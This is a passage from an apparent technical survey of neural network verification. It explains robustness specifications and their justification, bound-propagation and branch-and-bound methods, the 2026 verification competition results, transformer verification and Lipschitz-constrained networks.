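A box in 30 dimensions has over a billion corners, and most of them are probably not the embedding of any sentence. A counterexample may therefore be a point that no user could produce. A new paraphrase may also fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The proof covers only the small classifier, so its usefulness depends on the separate embedding model placing sentences with similar meanings close together.

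MetaRoom, another benchmark in the competition, bases its precondition on a physical movement. Its networks recognise objects in indoor scenes, and its designers simulate what the camera would see as it shifts or turns slightly. They record each pixel's lowest and highest values during the movement, and the precondition is the box formed by these ranges. A proof over the box covers every simulated view, but the box also contains images that combine one pixel from the start of the movement with its neighbour from the end. A network can fail on such an image and still be right for every real camera position.

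### Properties of a numerical estimate

Some networks output a number instead of a label, so "the same answer" must be defined with a tolerance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace studied a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in aircraft, to help plan maintenance on the ground. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a summary of their 2023 report, describes using formal methods to check the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour, and concludes that the tools need further development to handle larger models.

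The competition includes a version of this problem with three types of property. Robustness limits how far the estimate may move when some sensor readings change. Monotonicity requires the estimate to move in the expected direction when readings drift steadily. "If-then" properties require the estimate to fall in an expected range when the inputs lie in given ranges, much like the ACAS Xu properties.

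In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (2024), Kirov, Rollini and colleagues wanted properties that hold everywhere, but replaced them with local properties around the points of a test set to make verification practical. They left open how closely the local results approximate the global requirement.

Aviation and machine learning use the term "robustness" differently. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) sets out the aviation usage, in which "stability" concerns small disturbances around training points and "robustness" concerns inputs near the edge of the conditions the system is designed for. Aviation's "stability" is therefore close to what machine-learning papers call "local robustness".

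### Where the usual numbers come from

The radius 8/255 became the standard for CIFAR-10 after Madry, Makelov and colleagues used it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), the paper that made PGD the usual method for attack and training. Work on provable robustness often also uses 2/255. Wong, Schmidt and colleagues reported results at both radii in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018).

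The usual justification for a radius of 8/255 is that changes this small never alter the true label. That reasoning limits how large the radius can be, but it would also justify 6/255 or 10/255. A more practical reason to keep 8/255 is that new results remain comparable with old ones.

The smaller radius makes proofs easier. In one of the competition's benchmarks, a network trained for 2/255 on CIFAR-10 has a clean accuracy of 83.54% and a certified accuracy of 66.04%. A network with the same architecture trained for 8/255 reaches 57.19% and 35.49%. For TinyImageNet, a harder data set with 200 classes, the same benchmark uses a radius of 1/255. The radius shrinks as the task gets harder, even though a harder task does not reduce camera error or weaken attackers.

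Pham and Sun say they used a radius of 0.01 for their MNIST network but 0.001 for their CIFAR-10 network because they expected the latter to be less accurate and less robust. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.001 is only about a quarter of the step between adjacent 8-bit values, so the ball contains no other image that an ordinary 8-bit file can store. The certificates were still useful for studying whether retraining would break a proof, but they provide almost no evidence of resistance to altered image files.

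MetaRoom's smallest camera shifts are similarly tiny, at 0.01 millimetres. A camera on a moving robot shakes by far more than that, so the figure probably reflects what verifiers can handle rather than what robots need. In the bearing benchmark, sensor readings are changed by 5% to 40%, a range that gives verifiers problems of graded difficulty but does not describe the accuracy of any one sensor. In the power-grid benchmark, both the size of the input changes and the allowed violation were adjusted by checking whether PGD could easily find a failure. These choices are all reasonable for comparing verifiers, but it is misleading to quote the resulting proofs as evidence that a system is safe.

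The 2023 standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes how to select, apply and manage formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. It covers properties such as stability and reachability. Users are expected to define the inputs over which each property should hold. The standard does not prescribe a radius, so users have to justify their own.

### Does an ε-ball express "same meaning, same answer"?

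The argument for using an ε-ball as a specification has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Inputs with the same meaning should receive the same answer.
2. Every input within ε of x has the same meaning as x.
3. Therefore the network should give the same answer throughout the ball.

Most people would agree that inputs with the same meaning should get the same answer, at least in classification. Whether all inputs in the ball have the same meaning is an empirical question that depends on the radius and the image. Inputs outside the ball can also have the same meaning, as a slightly rotated photograph does. The specification is then incomplete but still worth proving. If an input inside the ball has a different meaning, the specification is wrong, and a proof of it guarantees that the model misclassifies at least one input.

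The example network's answer is provably A everywhere within 0.6 of (1, 1), since the lowest margin in that square is 0.05. Suppose the true class is B whenever x2 is below 0.5. The square extends down to x2 = 0.4, so the certificate guarantees that the network misclassifies the whole strip between 0.4 and 0.5, about 8% of the square. An attacker who moves the input from (1, 1) to (1, 0.45) changes its true class without changing the network's answer.

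This failure is called excessive invariance. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues demonstrated it in 2020 in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They altered MNIST images, within radii for which networks had been trained or certified, until human labellers saw a different digit. The networks kept their original answers, in some cases provably. They also found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples made excessive invariance worse, because a network trained to ignore every change within the ball is also trained to ignore the changes people rely on to tell digits apart.

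The radii in those experiments were large, up to 0.4 in the ℓ∞ norm. A change of 0.4 can raise a black background from 0 to 0.4 and lower a white pen stroke from 1 to 0.6, which leaves a fifth of the original contrast. At 0.5, every image could become the same uniform grey, so no classifier could be robust around two images with different labels.

The simplest reply is to use a smaller radius. A perturbation of at most 8/255 per pixel is very unlikely to turn a clear photograph of a horse into a photograph of something else, so the objection is much weaker for CIFAR-10 at that radius than for MNIST at 0.4. The objection still applies to images that are already ambiguous, and a smaller ball excludes more harmless changes.

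Another option is to choose the radius separately for each input. Katz and colleagues tested five points on one ACAS Xu network. For three of them, the network's answer stayed the same within a distance of 0.1. For the other two, it first changed at a distance between 0.025 and 0.05. They concluded that acceptable thresholds would need to be set individually. But these tests only measure how far the network's answer extends around each point. A suitable radius depends on how far that answer remains correct, which is determined by the true labels, and anyone who could compute that reliably would have little need for the network.

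A learned perturbation set replaces the ball with the output of a second network. One competition benchmark uses a generative model that produces slanted versions of a handwritten digit. The precondition is a ball in the model's internal coordinates, so moving within it changes the slant instead of altering pixels independently. This fits real variation better, but the premise about meaning now depends on the generative model, so someone still has to check that its images keep their labels and that it can produce the distortions that occur in practice.

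*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) goes further and uses the classifier's own activations (which neurons are on or off for a given class). In the example network, a specification could be "whenever the second hidden neuron outputs 0 and the first outputs more than 0.75, the answer is A". This is true for the network and covers an unlimited region with no centre or radius. However, because the specification groups inputs by the network's own features, it can require the same wrong answers the network gives. With the true boundary at x2 = 0.5, it requires answer A for (0.4, 0.45), which belongs to class B. Retraining can also change which inputs activate a neuron, and the same specification would then cover different inputs.

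### How to defend a threshold

The best-supported thresholds come from physical tolerances. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues) gives the example of a car on a straight road that extends 3 metres to either side of the centre line. A crosswind changes by at most 1 unit per time step, and a position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25 metres. A neural network receives the current and previous sensor readings and returns c, a change in sideways velocity. The car must never leave the road.

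The model of the car in Daggitt's slides (2026), *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*, makes it possible to derive the network's specification. Without steering or a change in the wind, the car moves as far sideways in the next step as in the last one. Its next position is therefore

p_next = 2·p_now − p_before + c + d,

where d is the change in the wind. The network sees readings s instead of true positions, and each reading equals the position plus an error e. Substituting gives

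p_next = (c + 2·s_now − s_before) − 2·e_now + e_before + d.

The sensor errors contribute at most 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 and the wind at most 1. The car stays within 3 metres if the part in brackets stays between −1.25 and 1.25, so this is the postcondition. The precondition is that both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre, because a car on the road is at most 3 metres away and the sensor can add 0.25. Because each number has a stated reason, anyone can update it. A cheaper sensor that is off by up to 0.3 metres would lower the limit of 1.25 to 1.1 and raise the limit of 3.25 to 3.3.

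The verifier works with rescaled inputs, so the limit of 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625. An automotive engineer can check the figure in metres but would be unlikely to notice an error in the rescaled one. Daggitt and colleagues built the Vehicle language so that people can write specifications in physical units and have a program convert them.

A threshold based on human perception needs evidence from experiments with people, and the right experiment depends on the threshold's purpose. For hidden attacks, the limit is the smallest change that people notice. For correct labels, it is the smallest change that makes people name a different object, which can be much larger. People notice the MNIST attack at 0.25 but still name the same digit, so it falls between the two limits.

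An attacker's budget is a good basis for a threshold only if something limits the attacker. A person who uploads an image file can change every pixel by any amount and has no reason to stop at 8/255. A sticker on a road sign changes few pixels but changes them a lot, which a small ℓ∞ ball does not allow. A limit is easier to justify when access is restricted, for instance when an attacker can tamper with at most two of a machine's sensors.

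Finally, a tolerable accident rate can determine a threshold, including the error threshold τ in a guarantee about accuracy. Suppose an operator accepts one accident in a million flights, disturbances larger than the certified radius cause an accident one time in a hundred, and smaller ones cause none. The radius must then be large enough that at most one flight in 10,000 meets a larger disturbance. An operator with records from 1,000 flights has probably never seen a disturbance that large and would have to extrapolate to set the radius.

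## Proving bounds on a network's outputs

Proving a specification means finding a positive lower bound on the margin that holds for every allowed input. The VNN-LIB query above encodes this problem for the example network, with inputs in the square of radius 0.5 around (1, 1). The lowest margin in that square is 0.25, but two of the three methods below cannot prove that it is positive.

| Method | Lower bound at radius ε | Bound at ε = 0.5 | Certifies radii below |
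|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1.25 − 4ε | −0.75 | 0.3125 |
| Linear limits | 1.25 − 3ε | −0.25 | 0.4167 |
| Splitting into two cases | 1.25 − 2ε | 0.25 | 0.625 |

The last radius is exact, because at 0.625 the square reaches the point (0.375, 0.375), where the margin is zero. A network with more than two classes needs one such bound for each rival class, and all of them must be positive.

### Intervals

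Interval bound propagation, or IBP, requires the least computation of these methods. It computes a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's value, layer by layer. Suppose the input intervals to a layer have midpoints c and half-widths r, and the layer computes z = Wx + b, where W is its matrix of weights and b its vector of biases. Then the intervals for z have midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU turns the interval from l to u into the interval from max(0, l) to max(0, u). Computing all the bounds takes about as long as running the network twice.

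In the example, x1 + x2 lies between 1 and 3, and x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1. After the ReLUs, the first neuron outputs at least 1 and the second at most 1, so the margin is at least 1 − 1 − 0.75 = −0.75.

That bound is too low because it combines two events that cannot happen together. The first neuron outputs 1 only at (0.5, 0.5), and the second only at (1.5, 0.5). Intervals don't track how neurons depend on the same inputs, so the method has to allow for both neurons outputting 1 at once. In a deep network the bounds get looser with every layer, and the final ones are usually too wide to prove anything unless the network was trained to keep them narrow.

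### Straight lines in place of ReLUs

CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, bounds the margin by a linear function of the inputs, so it keeps some of the dependence that intervals lose. Weighted sums are already linear, so only the ReLUs cause trouble, and often not all of them. A neuron is stable if its input has the same sign for every allowed x, because its ReLU is then linear too. An unstable neuron has an input z that can take either sign, with a lower limit l below zero and an upper limit u above it. Its output lies between two lines:

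αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the interval. The full procedure is:

1. Find l and u for every hidden neuron, by intervals or by treating each neuron as an output and running the steps below.
2. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
3. Replace each unstable ReLU by its upper line if its weight in the sum is negative, and by its lower line if the weight is positive.
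4. Substitute the weighted sums of the layer before and repeat until only the inputs are left. This gives m(x) ≥ c·x + d, for some list of coefficients c and a constant d.
5. The lowest value of the right-hand side over the ℓ∞ ball around x0 is c·x0 + d − ε Σ|ci|. For an ℓ2 ball, the Euclidean length of c replaces the sum.

In the example only the second neuron is unstable. Its weight is −1, so the upper line applies, and with l = −1 and u = 1 that line is (x1 − x2 + 1)/2. Therefore

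m ≥ (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 − 0.75 = 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 1.25.

This is 0.75 at the centre and can fall by 0.5 × (0.5 + 1.5) = 1 within the square, so the bound is −0.25.

The slope α doesn't matter here because the calculation never uses the lower line. It does matter for ReLU(x1 − x2) − 0.5·x1 on the same square, where the lower bound is −1.25 with α = 1 and −0.75, the true minimum, with α = 0. The original CROWN chose each slope by a fixed rule, while the later α-CROWN tunes the slopes by gradient ascent to make the lower bound as high as possible. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the proof holds no matter when the tuning stops.

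Zonotopes are another way to keep track of dependence. A zonotope describes each quantity as a midpoint plus multiples of shared unknowns that each lie between −1 and 1. In the example, x1 = 1 + 0.5·e1 and x2 = 1 + 0.5·e2. As *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains, zonotopes represent weighted sums exactly but replace each nonlinear step with a linear approximation plus an interval for the error. Here that error adds a third unknown, e3, and the margin becomes 1 + 0.25·e1 + 0.75·e2 − 0.25·e3, whose lowest value is again −0.25.

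The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) traces zonotopes to the analysis of physical control systems in 2005 and their first use on neural networks to 2018. Every unstable neuron adds an unknown, so tools drop some unknowns to stay fast. Zonotopes and intervals both belong to abstract interpretation, an older technique for analysing ordinary programs by following sets of values through them. Singh (2025) reviews the changes needed to make the technique work on networks, which are much larger and more nonlinear than the programs it was designed for.

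### Splitting into cases

The linear bound fails in the example because of one neuron, which has only two modes, so we can check each one separately. As before, the margin is 2·x2 − 0.75 where x1 ≥ x2 and x1 + x2 − 0.75 where x1 ≤ x2. Its lowest value in the square is 0.25 in both cases, and the two cases cover every input, so the property is proved.

Branch and bound turns this into a general algorithm:

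1. Compute a lower bound for the current case.
2. If the bound is positive, close the case.
3. If not, look for a real counterexample, for instance with PGD, and stop if there is one.
4. Otherwise split the case in two and start again with each half.

The property is proved when no open cases are left. For ReLU networks, splitting on neurons must eventually finish, because once every neuron has a fixed sign, the network is linear and the remaining problem is easy to solve exactly.

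A verifier can also split the input region. If it cuts the example's square into quarters, the linear method proves the property for three of them. The bound for the lower-left quarter is exactly zero, so the verifier has to cut that quarter into four again to complete the proof. This takes seven pieces instead of two. Splitting inputs works well on a network with five inputs, such as ACAS Xu, but a small colour image has 3,072 values, and halving every range once would produce 2^3072 pieces. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research agency CEA, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ones.

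Splitting on a neuron also fixes the sign of its input z, but ordinary bound propagation has no way to use that constraint. β-CROWN adds it with a multiplier. In a case where z ≥ 0, a quantity g is at least g − βz for any β ≥ 0, so a lower bound on g − βz is also a lower bound on g. Suppose g is 2·x1 − x2 and the case is x1 ≥ x2, so z = x1 − x2. Over the whole square, the lowest value of g is −0.5. With β = 1, the expression to bound is 2·x1 − x2 − (x1 − x2) = x1, which is at least 0.5. β-CROWN searches for good values of β while it tunes the slopes. The computation consists of matrix operations that a graphics processor (GPU) can run on thousands of cases at once.

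The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these techniques. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an addition called Clip-and-Verify, which removes the parts of an open case that the existing bounds already settle. On one class of control problems, Clip-and-Verify reduced the problem size and the total running time by more than half.

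### Handing the problem to a general solver

Another approach is to write the network as a set of equations and inequalities and give it to an existing solver. Mixed-integer programming describes each unstable ReLU, with input z and output a, by a switch δ that is either 0 or 1:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ uδ, a ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

The four inequalities force a = z when δ = 1 and a = 0 when δ = 0. A solver then looks for the lowest margin over all inputs and switch settings, and when it finishes, the answer is exact. If δ may take any value between 0 and 1, the inequalities reduce to the two lower limits 0 and z and the upper line used by CROWN. This relaxed problem is a linear program, which solvers handle quickly and use to rule out many switch settings at a time. The limits l and u strongly affect speed, so α,β-CROWN first tightens them with α-CROWN. It uses the mixed-integer formulation only on smaller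 networks.

Reluplex is an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a mixture of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution. It extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs. Its central idea, as *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) describes it, is to treat a ReLU's input and output as separate variables, let their values temporarily violate the ReLU function, and repair the violations during the search. On the example, the solver might begin with x1 = x2 = 0.5 and an output of 1 for the second neuron, which would give the negative margin it is searching for. But the neuron's input there is 0, so its output must also be 0. This repair makes the margin positive again. If repairs to the same neuron keep failing, the solver splits the problem into two cases by the sign of the neuron's input. In many problems, most neurons never need a split.

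In 2017, this was enough to handle networks about ten times larger than earlier exact methods could. The original ACAS Xu queries took from seconds to days, and some did not finish. NeuralSAT, a more recent tool, adds the main technique of modern logic solvers. When a combination of signs fails, it identifies the cause and excludes every other combination that would fail for the same reason.

### Why every exact method can be slow

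An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so there could be 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations of signs. With good bounds, a verifier usually needs to check only a tiny fraction of them, but probably no method can guarantee this. In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a given property is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but finding one or proving that none exists is at least as hard as many problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case.

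The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, ReLU(c − a − b) is 0 if that clause is satisfied and 1 if it is not. An input could also be a fraction, so each variable x gets a penalty, for example x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero only at 0 and 1 when x is between 0 and 1. The sum of all these terms is a small ReLU network whose output is zero exactly when the input solves the puzzle. A verifier that was always fast could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

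The result concerns the worst case, so we can infer little from it about any particular network. One benchmark in the 2026 competition consists of 100 such puzzles encoded as networks, with up to 100 variables each, and four tools answered all of them correctly. In the same competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds for many of them.

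### The convex relaxation barrier

When exact methods take too long, another option is a better approximation without splitting. The best one that treats each ReLU separately allows every pair (z, a) in the triangle where a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a lies on or below the upper line. CROWN uses only one lower line at a time, while a linear program can use all three sides for all neurons at once. In the example, the linear program's bound is still −0.25. It occurs at (0.5, 0.5), where the approximation allows the second neuron to output 0.5 although its real output is 0.

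Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that the fast verifiers of the time were all versions of this scheme. To measure how much the best version could achieve, they solved the linear programs exactly for normally and robustly trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which took more than 22 years of processor time. The exact solutions hardly narrowed the gap between what the existing fast verifiers could prove and what PGD could break. Better ways of choosing the lines would therefore not have helped much, and researchers who wanted tighter bounds had to stop treating each ReLU as a function of a single number.

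*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) does this by using the limits on each of the values that feed into a neuron, instead of only the limits on their weighted sum. In the example, x2 is never below 0.5, so ReLU(x1 − x2) is at most x1 − 0.5 throughout the square. Substituting this limit gives

m ≥ (x1 + x2) − (x1 − 0.5) − 0.75 = x2 − 0.25 ≥ 0.25,

which proves the property with no splitting at all. On a set of standard test problems, the fast algorithm in that paper proved more than any method behind the barrier could, even a perfect one.

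Other methods consider several neurons together. If a1 and a2 are the outputs of the example's two neurons, then a1 − a2 ≥ 1 everywhere in the square. This inequality proves the property immediately, although no limit on either neuron alone implies it. Inequalities like this one, which rule out impossible combinations of outputs, are called cutting planes. α,β-CROWN has used them since 2022, and BICCOS, a technique from 2024, derives them from branch and bound. When branch and bound shows that a combination of neuron signs contains no counterexample, BICCOS expresses that fact as an inequality and applies it to all the remaining cases.

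The barrier Salman and colleagues found limits only one family of verification methods. Some version of the difficulty will remain, since computing the tightest relaxation of an entire network is no easier than solving the original problem. In practice, tools tighten the relaxation as far as the computing time justifies and handle the rest by splitting the problem into smaller cases.

### The 2026 competition

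The annual verification competition best shows what these methods can do. Ladner and colleagues report that eleven teams entered thirteen tools in 2026, up from seven ranked tools the year before. The regular track, the main part, had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 instances. Each instance consists of one network, one specification and one time limit.

The proposer of each benchmark sets its time limits, which should total no more than six hours, though two of the 24 benchmarks exceeded this. Each safeNLP instance had 20 seconds and many image instances had 100. The organisers ran every tool on rented machines of equal cost, and most teams chose one with a single 24 GB GPU. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, an undecided instance earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150. The organisers then scaled the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool received 100,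 which made the highest possible total 2,400.

| Tool | Method | Score | Reported as true | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Optimised linear bounds, branch and bound | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | Mixture of most known methods | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes, branch and bound | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | Logic solving with bounds | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
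| SuperSimple | PGD, then linear bounds | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |
| SobolBox | Search for failures only | 450.8 | 204 | 355 |

α,β-CROWN came first, as it had in 2025. It solved 3,164 instances, or 94%.

Vibecheck, the runner-up, was a new entry from Stony Brook University. Its developers wrote the code over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. It uses intervals, linear bounds with tuned slopes, zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and its own branch and bound on the GPU. It tied with α,β-CROWN on 13 of the 24 benchmarks, beat it on two, and gave no wrong answers. α,β-CROWN is the product of years of research by several universities, so a good verifier now seems to take much less effort to build, at least for people who know the field. Almost all of Vibecheck's ideas come from published work, though its developers suspect the branch-and-bound part may be new.

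SuperSimple is a deliberately basic verifier that runs PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops without an answer if none of these resolves the instance. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Most of the failures in these benchmarks are therefore easy to find, and the more sophisticated methods mainly help with proofs. The comparison is a little unfair to simple bounds, because the designers of several image benchmarks had removed the images that CROWN could already verify. On the benchmark built from CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, SuperSimple proved nothing and α,β-CROWN proved 127 of 200 instances. On a malware classifier without that filter, SuperSimple proved 120 instances and α,β-CROWN proved 121.

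SobolBox samples a network's outputs instead of computing bounds on them. It spreads sample points evenly over the input region and improves the most promising ones with general optimisation methods, without using the network's internal structure. If the range of outputs it finds contains no violation, it reports that the property holds. Its developer says these reports are unsound, but the competition still gave it points for them because an answer of "true" counts as correct unless some tool produces a counterexample.

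This worked surprisingly well on networks with few inputs. SobolBox answered all 92 instances correctly on two benchmarks whose networks have two and four inputs. On safeNLP, whose networks have 30 inputs, it found 203 of the 662 known failures, while SuperSimple found all 662 using gradients. The 204 properties that SobolBox reported as true are not certified, though a reader of the results table could easily think they are.

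The scores also reflect a lot of expert tuning, since teams may choose settings for each benchmark. Someone who runs a downloaded verifier on a new network will probably get worse results.

### How large a network can be

The largest network in the regular track was VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG-16 instances, Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. The time limit was generous, averaging about 20 minutes per instance. The specifications allowed changes to anywhere from one pixel to every pixel, and changing only one leaves most of the network's neurons stable. These 18 proofs fall far short of establishing a certified accuracy for VGG-16 at a standard radius.

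A benchmark from control theory is at the other extreme, with a network of only 275 parameters and six inputs. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances, 68 of them by proof, and no other tool proved any.

The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how hard a property is to prove. The number of unstable neurons, which grows with the size of the input region, is a better one. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites an existing network into one that computes the same function but has more unstable neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove.

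Memory also limits the size of the networks that can be verified. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, point out that standard implementations of IBP, CROWN and α-CROWN keep all the weights and all the coefficients of the linear bounds on one GPU. The coefficients often take up more memory than the weights, since the bound for each neuron in one layer can involve every neuron in an earlier one. VGG-16's first layer has 3.2 million neurons, and storing every coefficient that connects them to the inputs would take almost 2 TB, about 80 times the memory of the competition's GPU. Tools avoid this because each of those neurons depends on only 27 input values, but neurons in later layers depend on more of the image. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapt two methods from the training of large models to spread the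 verifier's data over several GPUs, which allows larger networks to fit in memory but does not tighten the bounds.

### Transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are harder to verify than image classifiers of the same size. Their central operation, attention, multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, then applies softmax, which involves exponentials and a division. Splitting a ReLU's input range once, at zero, makes the ReLU exactly linear on each part, but a product stays nonlinear however many times the ranges of its factors are split. If two factors range over intervals of widths w1 and w2, even the tightest convex bounds on their product can be off by w1 × w2/4, so halving one interval only halves the error.

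The competition's vision transformers show how much harder this makes verification. The two networks have two or three layers each and between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, about 1/2,000 as many as VGG-16. Their designers also replaced the usual normalisation step with one that is easier to bound. The networks classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the radius is 1/255, an eighth of the usual one. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 instances within 100 seconds each. The benchmark leaves out images that a CROWN-style method or a strong attack could settle quickly, so the share for all images would be higher.

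Another tool, ACT, returned "true" for all 200. This may be a real advance, but the result is weak evidence of one because nearly all the findable counterexamples had been removed from the benchmark. A faulty verifier that always answered "true" would probably also have scored 100%, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

Several research groups are working on better bounds for attention. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, replace fixed limits with adjustable ones, much as α-CROWN did for the ReLU. Their method verifies many instances that earlier methods could not, and its advantage grows with network depth. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) instead makes the approximation more precise by bringing ReLUs into it. Duong, Le and Nguyen, from the group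 behind NeuralSAT, are aiming at much larger language models with a method called ZonoGPT, which Ladner and colleagues list among the group's 2026 papers.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a zonotope-based method to the complete GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The method aims to certify that the model's preferred next token (a word or part of one) stays ahead of all the others in its vocabulary of 50,257 when the input changes very slightly. At a radius of 0.002 and with a safety factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of 50 samples, but tests showed that some certificates at that setting were false. Raising the factor to 2.0 removed all the false certificates that the tests had found and lowered the certified share to 40%. Choosing a safety factor this way is sensible engineering, but a strict certificate needs a proved error limit, so the result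 is an estimate with a good record so far.

Another way to get a strict proof is to narrow the claim. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) extracts the part of GPT-2 responsible for one narrow task, replaces its attention with short programs that a solver can analyze, and requires the programs to match the original exactly on a stated, finite set of inputs. A solver can then fully answer questions about the extracted part. The proofs do not cover the rest of GPT-2 or any input outside that set.

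## Certificates from Lipschitz constants and from random noise

Bound propagation and branch and bound analyse the network afresh for every input, and the computation grows with the number of unstable neurons. Two other kinds of certificate avoid this analysis. A Lipschitz constant is a single number for the whole network that converts any margin into a certified radius. Randomised smoothing uses only the network's outputs, so it works for models far too large for a verifier, but it certifies a modified classifier and only with high probability.

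### Margin divided by slope

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the fastest rate at which its value can change anywhere. For the margin m, it is the smallest number L for which

|m(x′) − m(x)| ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖ for all x and x′.

An attacker who moves the input by at most ε can lower the margin m(x) by at most Lε, so the answer cannot change while ε is below m(x)/L. This ratio is the certified radius, and anyone who knows L can compute it from the network's scores in one ordinary run.

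A simple upper bound on L is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. In the example network, moving both inputs by ε in the ℓ∞ norm changes each hidden neuron's input by at most 2ε, so the first layer's constant is 2. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so its constant is 1. The margin subtracts one neuron's output from the other's, which gives another factor of 2. The product is 4, and at (1, 1) the radius is 1.25/4 = 0.3125. Intervals gave the same figure because both calculations assume the two neurons can reach their worst cases at the same time.

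The true constant is 2. Near (1, 1), the margin is given by either 2·x2 − 0.75 or x1 + x2 − 0.75. Both fall by at most 2ε, and no other region is steeper. The radius is then 1.25/2 = 0.625, which is exact.

The excess compounds in deep networks, so a bound that is 20% too high at each layer is about six times too high after ten layers. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, as Delattre and Cao point out. A large margin is also of little use without a known constant. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) track the margin of an ordinary 56-layer network as a CIFAR-10 image changes. The margin starts at 10.2 and reaches zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A network with a controlled constant has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

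### Networks with a constant of 1

The usual remedy is to build every layer with a constant of 1, so that the product is 1. In the ℓ2 norm, a weight matrix's constant is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. Dividing the matrix by that number is enough for a valid bound, but the result shrinks vectors in every direction that the original matrix stretched less, which reduces the margins. Designers therefore prefer orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. The example network's first layer is an orthogonal matrix multiplied by √2. Both of the network's layers have an ℓ2 constant of √2, and the product, 2, is the network's true constant.

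An ordinary training step would destroy orthogonality. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep it:

- A penalty in the loss pulls the weights towards orthogonality. They end up only close to it, so the constant is not strictly 1.
- A formula computes the weights from unconstrained parameters θ and always produces an orthogonal matrix. One such formula is the matrix exponential exp(θ − θᵀ). In two dimensions this is a rotation, and training adjusts its angle.
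- The training algorithm moves the weights only along the set of orthogonal matrices.

Training also has to produce large margins, because a Lipschitz constant of 1 with a margin near zero certifies only a tiny radius. The loss therefore typically penalises any margin below a target that depends on the desired radius.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report the best results of this kind in *LipNeXt*. They use the third approach, which needs much less computation per step, so they could train networks with up to 2 billion parameters. Earlier Lipschitz networks mostly had fewer than 100 million and improved little when made larger. All radii below are in the ℓ2 norm. ImageNet is a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

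| Data set | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at a larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% at 108/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.6% | 55.2% | 28.3% at 108/255 |
| TinyImageNet | 45.5% | 35.0% | 18.0% at 108/255 |
| ImageNet | 57.0% | 41.2% | not reported |
| ImageNet, separate model | 41.0% | not reported | 22.4% at 1 |

The CIFAR models also trained on images from a generative model. Such data help, but with diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

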